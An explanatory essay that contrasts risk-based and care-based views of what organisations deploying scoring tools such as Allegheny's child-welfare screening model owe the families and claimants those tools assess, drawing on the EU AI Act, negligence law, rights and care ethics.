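# Care or risk: two ways of saying what a deployed AI system owes the people it affects

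## What these systems do to people, and what it means to owe them something

Police forces, child protection agencies, benefit offices and health insurers use AI systems to help decide whom to watch, investigate, help or refuse. Many of these systems are statistical models that compare an organisation's records on a person with those of earlier people whose outcomes it knows. They produce a number, which a member of staff then acts on or sets aside. The people being assessed rarely use the software, and some never learn that it exists. People disagree about what the organisation owes them. One answer, from safety regulation, is framed in terms of risk, and the other, from moral philosophy, in terms of care.

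Hurley (2018), in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, reconstructed one such decision from the files of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. On the Wednesday after Thanksgiving 2016, a preschool teacher called the child abuse hotline there. A three-year-old had described a friend of her mother's bleeding and shaking on the floor at home, and the teacher had seen on the news that the mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The call screener, Timothy Byrne, looked the family up and found allegations going back to 2008, none of them substantiated. The new report fell short of the legal minimum for sending a caseworker. Byrne entered "Low risk", according to the fuller text in the Irish Examiner's reprint of the article.

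Byrne then clicked on the icon for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that gives each such call a score from 1 to 20. The score was 19, and he and his supervisor opened an investigation after all. A caseworker, Emily Lankes, found a home with little furniture and no beds, but with food in the refrigerator and three children who said they had no worries about their mother's care. For the next two months she could not reach the mother. In February she learned from a drug-treatment centre that the mother had failed her last three tests. The county got emergency authorisation from a judge and took the children away the same day. The two youngest later went to live with their fathers and, by the county's account, did very well.

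Without the score, the call might have gone no further than Byrne. But one case cannot show whether the tool works, and Hurley could not find out what in the family's history had produced the score of 19.

The tool's developer was a research team under Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The department is the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use. Byrne, his supervisor and Lankes were its front-line workers. The affected persons are everyone the output is about or acts on: the girl, her two siblings and her mother, and also the children's three fathers, whose histories were in the same county databases.

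### Score, threshold and target variable

A risk score ranks people by their predicted chance of some event. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the second version of their score. They took 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated and attached 451 facts to each, drawn from sources such as jail, probation, mental health and birth records. They then fitted a regression that kept 126 of those facts and gave each a weight. For a new call, the model combines the weighted facts into a predicted chance. The developers sorted the children by that chance and divided the list into twenty equal bands, so that a 20 marks the top 5% and a 19 the next 5%. The score shows only where a child ranks, so a 19 does not mean a 95% chance of the event.

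The ranking is informative but far from perfect. If we pick at random one child whom a court later removed from home and one whom it did not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 74% for Black children and 77% for other children.

A threshold is the score above which the deployer flags a person or takes an action. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes two. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it defaults to no investigation. Supervisors may override either default and regularly do. No calculation determines these thresholds, because where to draw them depends on which mistakes one minds more. The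 county has widened the low-risk default since 2019, when it covered only scores below 11 in families whose children were all 12 or older.

These rules govern reports of neglect, truancy and the like, which made up about 82% of referrals in the later period covered by Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of physical or sexual abuse, whatever a model predicts. Investigators never see the score, so the county concludes that it doesn't influence later decisions to remove a child. But in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, called the first screening the most consequential decision because contact with an investigator raises the chance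 of removal. The Pittsburgh call supports him to the extent that the score led the county to send Lankes, whether or not she knew what it was.

The target variable is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The county wants to know whether a child will come to serious harm, but no database records that reliably. The model therefore predicts an outcome that is recorded, whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that such a model may forecast what the child protection system will do rather than the danger to the child. Yet on its public page, the county describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

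The version in use when Byrne took the call also predicted whether anyone would report the child again. Screeners saw whichever score was higher, so the 19 that led to a caseworker's visit may have been a prediction of another report. The developers later dropped this target, partly because a custody dispute can generate repeated calls and partly because Black children were most over-represented at the reporting stage.

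To find out how far removal tracks real harm, the developers compared scores with hospital records. After a high-risk referral, a child's odds of hospital treatment for an abusive injury were 1.46 times those of other referred children. The developers also tested cancer, which a measure of maltreatment should not predict, and found no clear link across all children. But among non-Black children, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer, slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injury. The scores do carry information about children's health and safety, but given the cancer result, it is less certain than the developers conclude that this information is specifically about abuse.

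### Counting the mistakes

Suppose people report 1,000 families to an agency, and in 50 of them a child will come to serious harm. At a given threshold, the tool flags 100 families, including 30 of those 50.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 100 families, and harm occurs in 30 of them, so the other 70 are false alarms. Harm occurs in 50 families in total, so the tool misses 20. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 30/100, or 30%. Its detection rate, the share of cases of harm it catches, is 30/50, or 60%.

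Whether this is a good tool depends on what it is compared with. A flagged family is six times as likely as the average family to see serious harm (30% against 5%), which helps an agency that cannot visit everyone. Yet seven in ten flagged families would have had no such harm. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a tool that flagged nobody would protect no one but would classify 950 of 1,000 families correctly, compared with 910 for this tool.

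Screeners without a model also make both kinds of mistake. Hurley reports that between 2010 and 2014 the county received 18 calls that preceded a child's death or grave injury from a parent's maltreatment. Staff had closed eight of them without an investigation.

Real cases are also harder to sort than invented ones. If an agency visits a flagged family and its help prevents the harm, the family appears in the table as a false alarm. And the table doesn't show whether the agency's visits helped the other 30 families.

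### Two meanings of "risk"

In safety law, a risk is something a product or system creates for people. The European Commission's *Article 3*, from its online edition of the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For the family in Pittsburgh, the risks from the deployed system would include an investigation without good cause, a needless separation, or the file on a child in danger being closed because of a low score.

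In child protection and policing, "risk" more often describes a person. Staff call a family high-risk or a claimant a fraud risk, and risk scores measure risk in this sense. The affected person is treated as the source of the danger, or as the place where the agency expects to find it. In the Pittsburgh call, one score covered both a girl who might be in danger and a mother who might be the source of it.

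Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, argue that the second meaning tends to crowd out the first. Predictive models compute risk from clients' characteristics and leave out the agency's own conduct. In caseworkers' notes about families at one Midwestern agency, they found that the child welfare system was itself a considerable source of risk, because workers watched parents too closely and gave them little say. This evidence comes from a single agency, and they warn of biases in such notes, but the conceptual point does not depend on it. An agency that lowers its threshold from 18 to 15 will miss fewer children in danger but investigate more families without cause, and saying only that it "reduced risk" leaves out those added investigations.

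### Who owes, and to whom

A regression cannot apologise or change its policy, so the obligations fall on the people who build and use it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that AI systems "do not spontaneously come into existence"; an organisation decided to use one. It adds that an organisation often takes on a system whose important choices someone else has already made. Responsibility can lie with whoever made each choice. In Allegheny, the developers selected the target variable and the facts used to calculate the score. The county commissioned the tool, adopted the thresholds, decided who sees the score and controls what happens after a flag. Both therefore have obligations.

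The county places final responsibility on its front-line staff, who can override the tool. This is partly right, since screeners owe each family a fair assessment of the call. But the Associated Press reported that for more than two years, a technical fault sometimes showed screeners wrong scores. Screeners can be held responsible for following a score despite good evidence against it, but hardly for errors in the score itself.

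Organisations can owe people more than the law requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from a hospital algorithm that had broken no regulator's rule and asks what else organisations owe the people their systems score. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats those who decide with algorithms as agents of the public, including private firms in areas such as housing and credit, where the law already forbids arbitrary or biased decisions. The agent knows far more about the process than the public does, so it can cut corners or conceal what it does. This account explains why a deployer must answer to somebody, but not what it owes one particular family, whose interest may differ from the public's.

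That family seldom chose the relationship. A teacher made the Pittsburgh call, and the mother repeatedly asked Lankes why the county was investigating her. Families and their lawyers may not know their scores. According to a local family lawyer, a judge once demanded a score and the county resisted, saying it did not want to influence the case. The head of the department also fears that parents who learn their scores might stop seeking services. Much of the data comes from public services, so the families who rely on those services most have the longest records to score.

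People who apply for a benefit have a little more choice, though they often have nowhere else to go. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a system that flags applications for possible fraud, which can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, and one that ranks people for a limited supply of home-care hours.

### Vulnerability as a position

The AI Act sometimes addresses vulnerability by listing vulnerable groups. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, published by Oxford University Press, points out that the Act defines 68 terms but not vulnerability. *Article 7* of the Act has more helpful wording. It lists what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the high-risk category. One criterion is how far there is "an imbalance of power", or how far people are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer", because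 of, for example, status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age. Another is how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out.

Under this wording, vulnerability describes a person's position in relation to someone else, and it comes in degrees. The mother in Pittsburgh was vulnerable to a county that could ask a judge to take her children away, held records of her arrests and used a score she could not see. A richer parent treated for the same addiction at a private clinic would probably have appeared less in the county's data. If the mother recovered or found a good lawyer, she would be less vulnerable to the county.

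*The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (Galli and Novelli, 2024) links this to the work of Florencia Luna and Martha Fineman. Luna describes vulnerability as overlapping layers, some of them temporary. Fineman holds that everyone is vulnerable, because everyone has a body that can come to harm, and that how vulnerable a person is depends on social conditions. Galli and Novelli also observe that the imbalance existed before the software. The AI Act's *Recital 58* describes people who claim public assistance as typically dependent on it and in a vulnerable position towards the authorities, and this would still be true if the authorities switched off the model and used paper files. Article 7 also has a practical limit, because it guides the Commission in revising a list and gives claimants nothing to invoke directly.

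### The two framings

On the risk-based framing, those who deploy a system owe it to the people affected to try to identify the harms it may do them and to estimate how likely and severe each one is. They must then reduce those harms to a level they can justify.

The care-based framing draws on care ethics, the moral theory begun by Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings that starts from relationships, dependence and particular needs. On this view, deployers owe affected people attention to their needs and must take responsibility for meeting them. They must also respond competently and ask those people whether the response met their needs.

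## The case for treating the obligation as one of limiting risk

The risk-based view starts from the fact that any organisation making decisions about thousands of people will get some of them wrong, with or without software. A county cannot promise every family the right decision, but it can measure how often its decisions go wrong and how much harm they do, compare the result with a standard it set beforehand, and reduce the errors until a named official will take responsibility for the risk that remains, which risk managers call residual risk. On this view, a county that has done all this honestly has met its obligation even to a family that its system then harms, although it may still owe that family an apology or compensation.

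### The risk management cycle

The EU's AI Act is the most far-reaching law built on this idea. Its rules become stricter as the risk rises, and most applications, such as spam filters, face few rules or none, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers: prohibited uses, high-risk uses that are tightly regulated, limited-risk uses that must meet transparency requirements, and the rest, which are largely unregulated. The prohibitions can be narrower than they sound. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that police may not predict that an individual will commit a crime based solely on a profile or a personality assessment, but the Act does not ban other kinds of crime prediction.

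The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, before anyone measures a particular system. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes public authorities' decisions on benefits and healthcare, the pricing of health insurance, the triage of emergency patients, and police predictions of who will offend or become a victim of crime. It does not name child protection screening, and its entry on victims covers only law enforcement bodies and those acting for them. A European agency's tool like Allegheny's would therefore count as high-risk only if regulators treated an investigation as a decision about access to a public service, which is a strained reading.

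A health insurance system's risk tier can depend on which step it informs. The European Commission reads the high-risk entry as covering software that sets premiums, but not software that checks whether a claim is valid or how much to pay on it. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation may well suffer more than one whose premium goes up, so the tiers match the severity of harm only roughly.

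Once a system is on the list, the European Commission's *Article 9* obliges its provider, the organisation that develops it, to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. Take a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable ways it could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as by wrongly suspending an honest claimant's payments. It must estimate those risks both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, for instance by staff who refuse every flagged claim unread. It must design the risks out as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give deployers the information they need. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. If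 data from actual use reveal new risks, it must repeat the process. Each time, it must reduce the residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

The cycle covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it leaves out much of what happens to claimants. An honest claimant might be best protected if the benefit office kept paying while it investigated, but that is the office's decision, not a feature of the software. Deployers have their own duties, including human oversight and, for some, an impact assessment.

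None of the high-risk duties applies yet, so there is no evidence on how well Article 9 works as a legal duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late and compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private insurer that keeps an old pricing model unchanged could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely.

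The nearest American equivalent, the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. According to Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), organisations map their risks by finding and describing them, measure them in numbers where possible, and then manage them, which can include choosing an alternative without AI or switching a system off. Governing means setting up the internal accountability that lets staff challenge a risky design. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, adds that an organisation should stop deployment where severe harm is already occurring, until it can manage the risk. It also recommends comparing a system with the human performance it replaces, but notes that this is hard because people and machines do tasks differently.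 NIST is now revising the framework.

### From costs to a threshold

A deployer still has to decide how high the predicted risk must be before it acts on a particular person. Decision theory has a rule for this. Let p be the chance that a child will come to serious harm, C_FP how bad a false alarm would be, and C_FN how bad a missed case would be.

If the agency investigates, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Investigating is the better choice when

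(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Only the ratio matters, so the agency does not have to put a monetary value on a child's suffering. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived an equivalent rule for when doctors should treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. The same arithmetic fits the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. There, a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

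The rule also shows whether a tool is worth using at all. In the invented example of 1,000 families, 50 children will come to serious harm, and the tool flags 100 families, including those of 30 of the 50 children. The table gives the total loss under each of three policies, measured in false alarms.

| A missed case is as bad as | Threshold | Investigate nobody | Investigate flagged families | Investigate everyone |
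|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 false alarms | 33% | 100 | 110 | 950 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 450 | 250 | 950 |
| 99 false alarms | 1% | 4,950 | 2,050 | 950 |

The tool makes the same predictions in every row, but following it is the best policy only in the middle row. At a ratio of 2, even the flagged families' average chance of harm, 30%, is below the threshold. At a ratio of 99, even the unflagged families' average chance, about 2.2%, is above it.

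These figures assume that an investigation always prevents the harm. The threshold also depends on the treatment effect, the difference the intervention makes to the child's outcome, which a risk score cannot measure. If investigations prevent only a third of the harm they target, then for an agency with a ratio of nine, each correct flag does as much good as three false alarms do harm, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. An agency whose help does little good should therefore intrude on fewer families.

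An agency also cannot apply the rule directly to a score like Allegheny's, which ranks children by their chance of removal from home. It would first need to know how often serious harm later occurs at each score.

### The legal duty of care

Much of negligence law is about risk, although the term "duty of care" might suggest that it sides with care ethics. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a British case about a snail allegedly in a bottle of ginger beer, Lord Atkin held that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that they can foresee would be likely to injure those closely affected. The drinker had not bought the bottle herself, so the manufacturer owed the duty to a stranger with whom it had no contract. A family that doesn't know an agency is scoring it is in a similar position.

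The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known answer to the question of how much care is reasonable in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand said this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Under his test, the owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B < P × L.

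Suppose a county could spend $20,000 a year on a monthly check to catch technical faults like the one that showed Allegheny's screeners wrong scores. Without the check, there is a 2% chance each year that a wrong score leads staff to close the file on a child who then suffers injuries that a court would value at $5 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. By Hand's formula, the county would owe the check if it removed the whole risk, but could leave it out if it removed only a tenth, because the county would then be spending $20,000 a year to prevent $10,000 in expected losses.

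Lawyers disagree about how well the formula describes negligence law. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued in 1972 that it described what courts were doing. The legal scholar Richard Wright has replied that courts seldom decide cases by it, and American juries are usually told to consider what a reasonable person would do, not given an equation. But likelihood, severity and the burden of precautions are also the main factors in the American Law Institute's current restatement of the law, so the risk-based reading does not depend on one judge. However, the common law seldom obliges people to rescue a stranger from a danger they did not create, so a person or organisation can satisfy the legal duty of care without doing anything to meet someone's needs.

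### What a common standard offers strangers

The risk-based view helps a deployer decide where to focus its effort. NIST warns that trying to remove every risk can be counterproductive because it wastes resources needed for the gravest risks. A benefit office that examined every claim with equal thoroughness would keep all its claimants waiting. Staff who owe everyone unlimited attention will ration it, and they may do so without admitting it or by favouring those who complain loudest.

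People who come before different officials also have a claim to the same treatment. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared asylum decisions in the United States. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. It is hard to believe that differences between the applicants explain such a large gap. A model gives the same score to the same recorded facts, whoever is on duty. That is a real gain, but it guarantees equal treatment only for people with the same records, and families that rely on public services have the longest records.

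A numerical standard is also easier to challenge than a supervisor's hunch about a family, because an agency can publish its threshold and error rates for outsiders to check. The AI Act requires developers to choose their metrics before testing, so they cannot pick the ones that make their system look best afterwards. Anyone can ask why Allegheny's model ranked Black children slightly less accurately than others, because its developers calculated and published the difference.

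### Statistical and expert judgement

Defenders of the risk-based view can also point to seventy years of research on prediction. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between experts and simple formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

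A likely explanation for that last finding is that experts give too much weight to vivid details from an interview. A formula also applies the same weights every time. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas that weighted every factor equally could do better than experts, which suggests that consistency accounts for much of the advantage.

Later studies of court decisions support the same conclusion, though less consistently. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions in New York City and estimated that a model could have reduced the failures judges try to prevent, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 25% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number of people in jail by up to 42% without more failures. The researchers had to make assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released, since nobody could observe it. In the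 same year, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that untrained volunteers who saw seven facts about a defendant predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used by American courts. The volunteers were told after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely are.

A formula can predict better than an expert and still predict poorly. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams detailed data on thousands of American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as eviction and children's school grades. The best models were only slightly more accurate than a simple benchmark with four variables, and none was very accurate. An agency deciding about a family therefore has reason to distrust confident forecasts, whether they come from a formula or an expert.

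Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. In practice, people think they have found such exceptions too often. The research strongly supports using statistics for prediction where the target variable is a good one and the same facts recur in many cases. It offers little guidance on which outcome to predict or how to help the person afterwards, and most of it compares a formula with an unaided expert, whereas screeners in Allegheny combine the two.

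### Who sets the costs?

The threshold formula needs a ratio of costs, which data alone cannot supply. Kaminski argues that risk regulation tends to hide such value judgements inside technical decisions, where voters cannot influence them. Her example is the debate over algorithmic fairness, which specialists treated as mathematical before its political content became clear. Deciding whether residual risk is acceptable raises the same problem. Article 9 does not specify who must make that judgement or by what standard, and the developer will initially decide. NIST openly declines to prescribe a tolerance for risk and leaves it to organisations, subject to law and industry norms. Yet it recognises that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities.

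The people who accept the risk are often not those who bear it, and their incentives differ. If a child dies after an agency closed the file, the head of the agency faces an inquiry and press coverage. Seventy unnecessary investigations distress seventy families and may draw no public reaction. An agency left to itself may well put too much weight on avoiding missed cases, more to protect itself than to protect children.

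Defenders of the risk approach can reply that every way of deciding involves this choice. A screener without a model also trades false alarms against missed cases, probably without noticing, and the next screener may trade them differently. With a model, anyone can calculate the trade-off from the threshold. A threshold of p implies that a missed case is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. An agency that investigates at a 5% chance of harm is acting as though a missed case were 19 times as bad, and at 20% as though it were four times as bad. A council or a parents' group can dispute a figure like that. Kaminski herself would keep risk regulation but involve more of the people affected in assessing harms and set standards through public rulemaking.

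This answers the objection that the method necessarily hides the value judgments behind it. But the risk-based framing is still incomplete, because the formula shows how to act consistently on a view of the costs, not whose view should count. An agency that publishes its accuracy but not its cost ratio withholds the part the public is best placed to judge.

Kaminski also observes that risk regulation usually presumes that the technology will go ahead and only needs adjusting. The AI Act does ban some uses, and NIST tells organisations to stop when the risk is unacceptable. But a developer that is several years into a project and judges its own residual risk has a strong incentive to keep adjusting the system rather than stop.

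### Rights as a separate position

Some critics deny that everything owed to people belongs in the calculation. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which an individual can play against a policy that would benefit the community as a whole. On the rights-based view, a deployer owes each affected person privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing, among other things, and cannot make up for violating one person's rights by helping others. In the invented example, the agency investigates 70 families without need and reaches 30 where a child is in danger. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this is a success on the risk-based view. A parent in one of the 70 families can still demand to know what law allowed the agency to search her records and whether it could have protected children by less intrusive means.

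Most rights can be restricted, but the test differs from a cost calculation. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a restriction must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate to a legitimate aim. In July 2026, EU lawmakers banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Because the ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, they considered these conditions when they adopted it.

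Courts apply similar tests to systems that score people. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find people at higher risk of committing benefit fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it held, without needing an error rate, that the legislation did not fairly balance that aim against the right to private life, partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to verify.

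Rights are also easy to overlook in a process that rewards measurement. Kaminski gives the example of an agency that wants to reduce the harms of facial recognition. It can measure how often the software misidentifies someone, so it will work on reducing those errors. If it succeeds, the system will track everybody accurately, but the effect of constant surveillance on public life, for which the agency has no measure, will remain.

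Alessandro Mantelero, whom Kaminski cites for the opposing view, argues in *Beyond Data* (2022) that risk assessment can and should protect human rights. Article 9 already requires developers to reduce risks to fundamental rights. Assessing risks in advance may also protect people who would never go to court. Rights law also tolerates some error, since it allows criminal trials even though every criminal justice system convicts some innocent people.

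In practice, each view depends on the other. A judge can hardly decide whether a fraud detection system is proportionate without knowing roughly how many honest claimants it flags. But a low error rate does not make up for a missing legal basis, or for refusing a claimant who asks for reasons and a hearing. The risk-based view allows a deployer to justify the pattern of its decisions to the public, while the rights-based view requires a justification to each person, who can challenge it in court.

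Rights also differ from care. Ericson, Carli and colleagues, in *AI Policy for Whom?*, argue that liberal rights presuppose a self-sufficient person who needs only protection from outside threats. Many people lack the money or knowledge to enforce a right, and some do not know they have it. An American constitutional case illustrates the difference between rights and care. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, recorded repeated signs that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him, but left the boy at home. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights, because the Constitution did not oblige the state to protect him from private violence.

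Other legal systems go further. In *Z and Others v United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found that a local authority had violated the rights of four siblings by failing for years to protect them from severe neglect. Rights can therefore include a claim to protection, though usually only to a minimum level and often only after the harm is done. In the Pittsburgh case, a rights-based approach could have given the mother notice of the score, reasons for the investigation and a hearing before a judge, but it would not necessarily have got her effective treatment or put beds in the house.

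## The case for treating the obligation as one of care

When Emily Lankes visited the family in Pittsburgh, she found three children living in a home without beds. On the risk-based view, the main question is whether the county was right to send her. A care ethicist would also want to know who would find the beds, who was helping the mother with her drug treatment, and whether anyone had asked her what would help. By this standard, an agency that accurately assesses a family's danger but leaves its needs unmet has done only part of its job.

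### Where care ethics came from

Care ethics began as a criticism of a scale devised by the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which ranked people's moral reasoning in six stages, from fear of punishment up to universal principles. He based the scale on a study that followed 84 boys for twenty years, as Villegas-Galaviz and Martin point out in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (2023). Women often scored at the third stage, where being good means helping and pleasing others. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that the fault lay in the scale, which had no place for moral reasoning that starts from relationships.

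Gilligan's best-known example is a pair of eleven-year-olds she calls Jake and Amy. An interviewer asked them whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that his wife needs to survive and that he cannot afford. Jake said yes, because a life is worth more than money, and compared the dilemma to a maths problem. Amy thought Heinz should neither steal the drug nor let his wife die. If he went to prison, his wife might have nobody to help her the next time she fell ill, so he should talk to the druggist or find a way to borrow the money. Amy's answer looks evasive on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan thought she was answering a different question. In a 1987 essay, Gilligan described the question as changing from "What is just?" to "How to respond?"

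Allegheny's call screeners face a choice between two options, as Jake did, because the software's defaults are to investigate or not to. Amy would look for another option, such as a childcare place for the girl or a visit from someone who has no power to take her away.

In *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care* (1987), the American political theorist Joan Tronto rejected the common reading of Gilligan's work as proof of a "women's morality". Later evidence supports her. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled 113 studies in 2000 and found only small differences between the sexes in how much people used care or justice reasoning.

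Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, described care as a relation between two people in *Caring* (1984). The carer gives the other person her full attention and for a time puts that person's aims before her own. The cared-for person completes the relation by recognising the care. If a family experiences a caseworker's visits only as surveillance, the caseworker has not cared for them in Noddings' sense, however good her intentions and however hard she worked. But recognition cannot be the test of whether an agency acted rightly, because a mother whose children have just been removed under an emergency order is unlikely to see any care in it, even if the order saved their lives.

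In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Virginia Held treats care as both a kind of work and a value for judging how well people do it. She keeps a place for justice, especially in law, but considers care more basic because without it no child would survive to claim rights.

Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) draws on her life with a daughter who has severe cognitive disabilities. Kittay argues that political theories which picture society as an agreement among independent equals leave out people who cannot be independent. They also leave out carers, who cannot compete on equal terms while spending the day on another person's needs. She calls her remedy doulia, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby, and argues that society owes similar support to everyone who does caring work. The mother in Pittsburgh was a possible danger to her children, but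 they also depended on her, and a risk score reflects only the danger. If drug treatment works for her, it may protect the children better than inspections would.

### Tronto's phases of care

Tronto made these ideas applicable to organisations. In 1990, she and Berenice Fisher defined care as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. This is broad enough to include mending a boiler. *Defining Care* (Tronto 2008), an excerpt from her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, narrows the definition by excluding most forms of protection. Care starts from what other people need, whereas protection starts from the harm they might do. By this test, software that looks for fraudulent benefit claims is protection rather than care, even when a welfare office runs it. Protecting public money may still be a legitimate aim. Child protection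 is harder to classify, because the agency may have to protect a child from a parent while caring for both.

Fisher and Tronto divided care into four phases, and Tronto (2013), in *Care*, matches each with a value. An invented case can show what these phases and values would require of a benefits system. A claimant with depression stops opening her letters and misses a deadline, and the system is about to stop her payments.

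The first phase is "caring about", and its value is attentiveness. Somebody has to notice the need. In this office's data, a claimant who missed the deadline because she is ill looks the same as one who has found a job and no longer wants the money. An attentive office would find out why she missed the deadline before it stopped paying her. It would also look for people who qualify for help but have never applied, and so do not appear in its data.

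Next comes "taking care of", which requires someone to accept responsibility for the need and decide how to respond. If the fraud team, the payments team and the software supplier all regard the claimant as someone else's case, nobody will help her, even though the system has flagged her. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, recommends naming the people who hold this responsibility. Otherwise they escape notice, and the blame falls on front-line staff who may not have the resources to do better.

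Care-giving is the direct work of meeting a need, and it requires competence. Tronto treats competence as a moral matter rather than a technical one, so an office that means well but refers the claimant to a helpline nobody answers has failed her. Tronto also denies that money alone meets a need, because someone still has to turn it into meals and a warm room. Restarting the payments will not be enough if the claimant is too ill to shop or to fill in next month's form.

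Care-receiving requires responsiveness, because the carer has to find out how the person has responded to the help. The first view of the need may have been wrong, or the help may have caused a new problem. In one of Tronto's examples, a disabled woman would rather feed herself, even though the volunteer who delivers her hot meals could feed her faster.

 

The benefit office would need to ask the claimant whether its phone calls helped or frightened her. The hospital records that Allegheny's developers used to check their scores cannot show whether families found the county's visits helpful.

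Tronto added a fifth phase, caring with, in her book *Caring Democracy* (2013). It requires a society to share the work and benefits of care in a way consistent with its commitment to equality and freedom, and to give everyone a say in how. Claimants would then not only comment on their own cases but also help decide whether the office should use the system at all and what should happen after a flag.

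Tronto expects care to be poor when its phases are disconnected, for example when officials decide how to meet a need without ever seeing the people who have it. Allegheny separates the phases by withholding the score from its investigators. This may make their decisions more independent, but the person who visits the family may not know what caused the concern.

She also warns that an agency that treats people's needs as fixed is likely to harm them. One of her examples is a frail woman with osteoporosis who refuses to move into assisted living because the homes near her do not allow pets. An assessment of her mobility and fracture risk would probably recommend the move, but it would overlook how much poorer her life would be without her dog.

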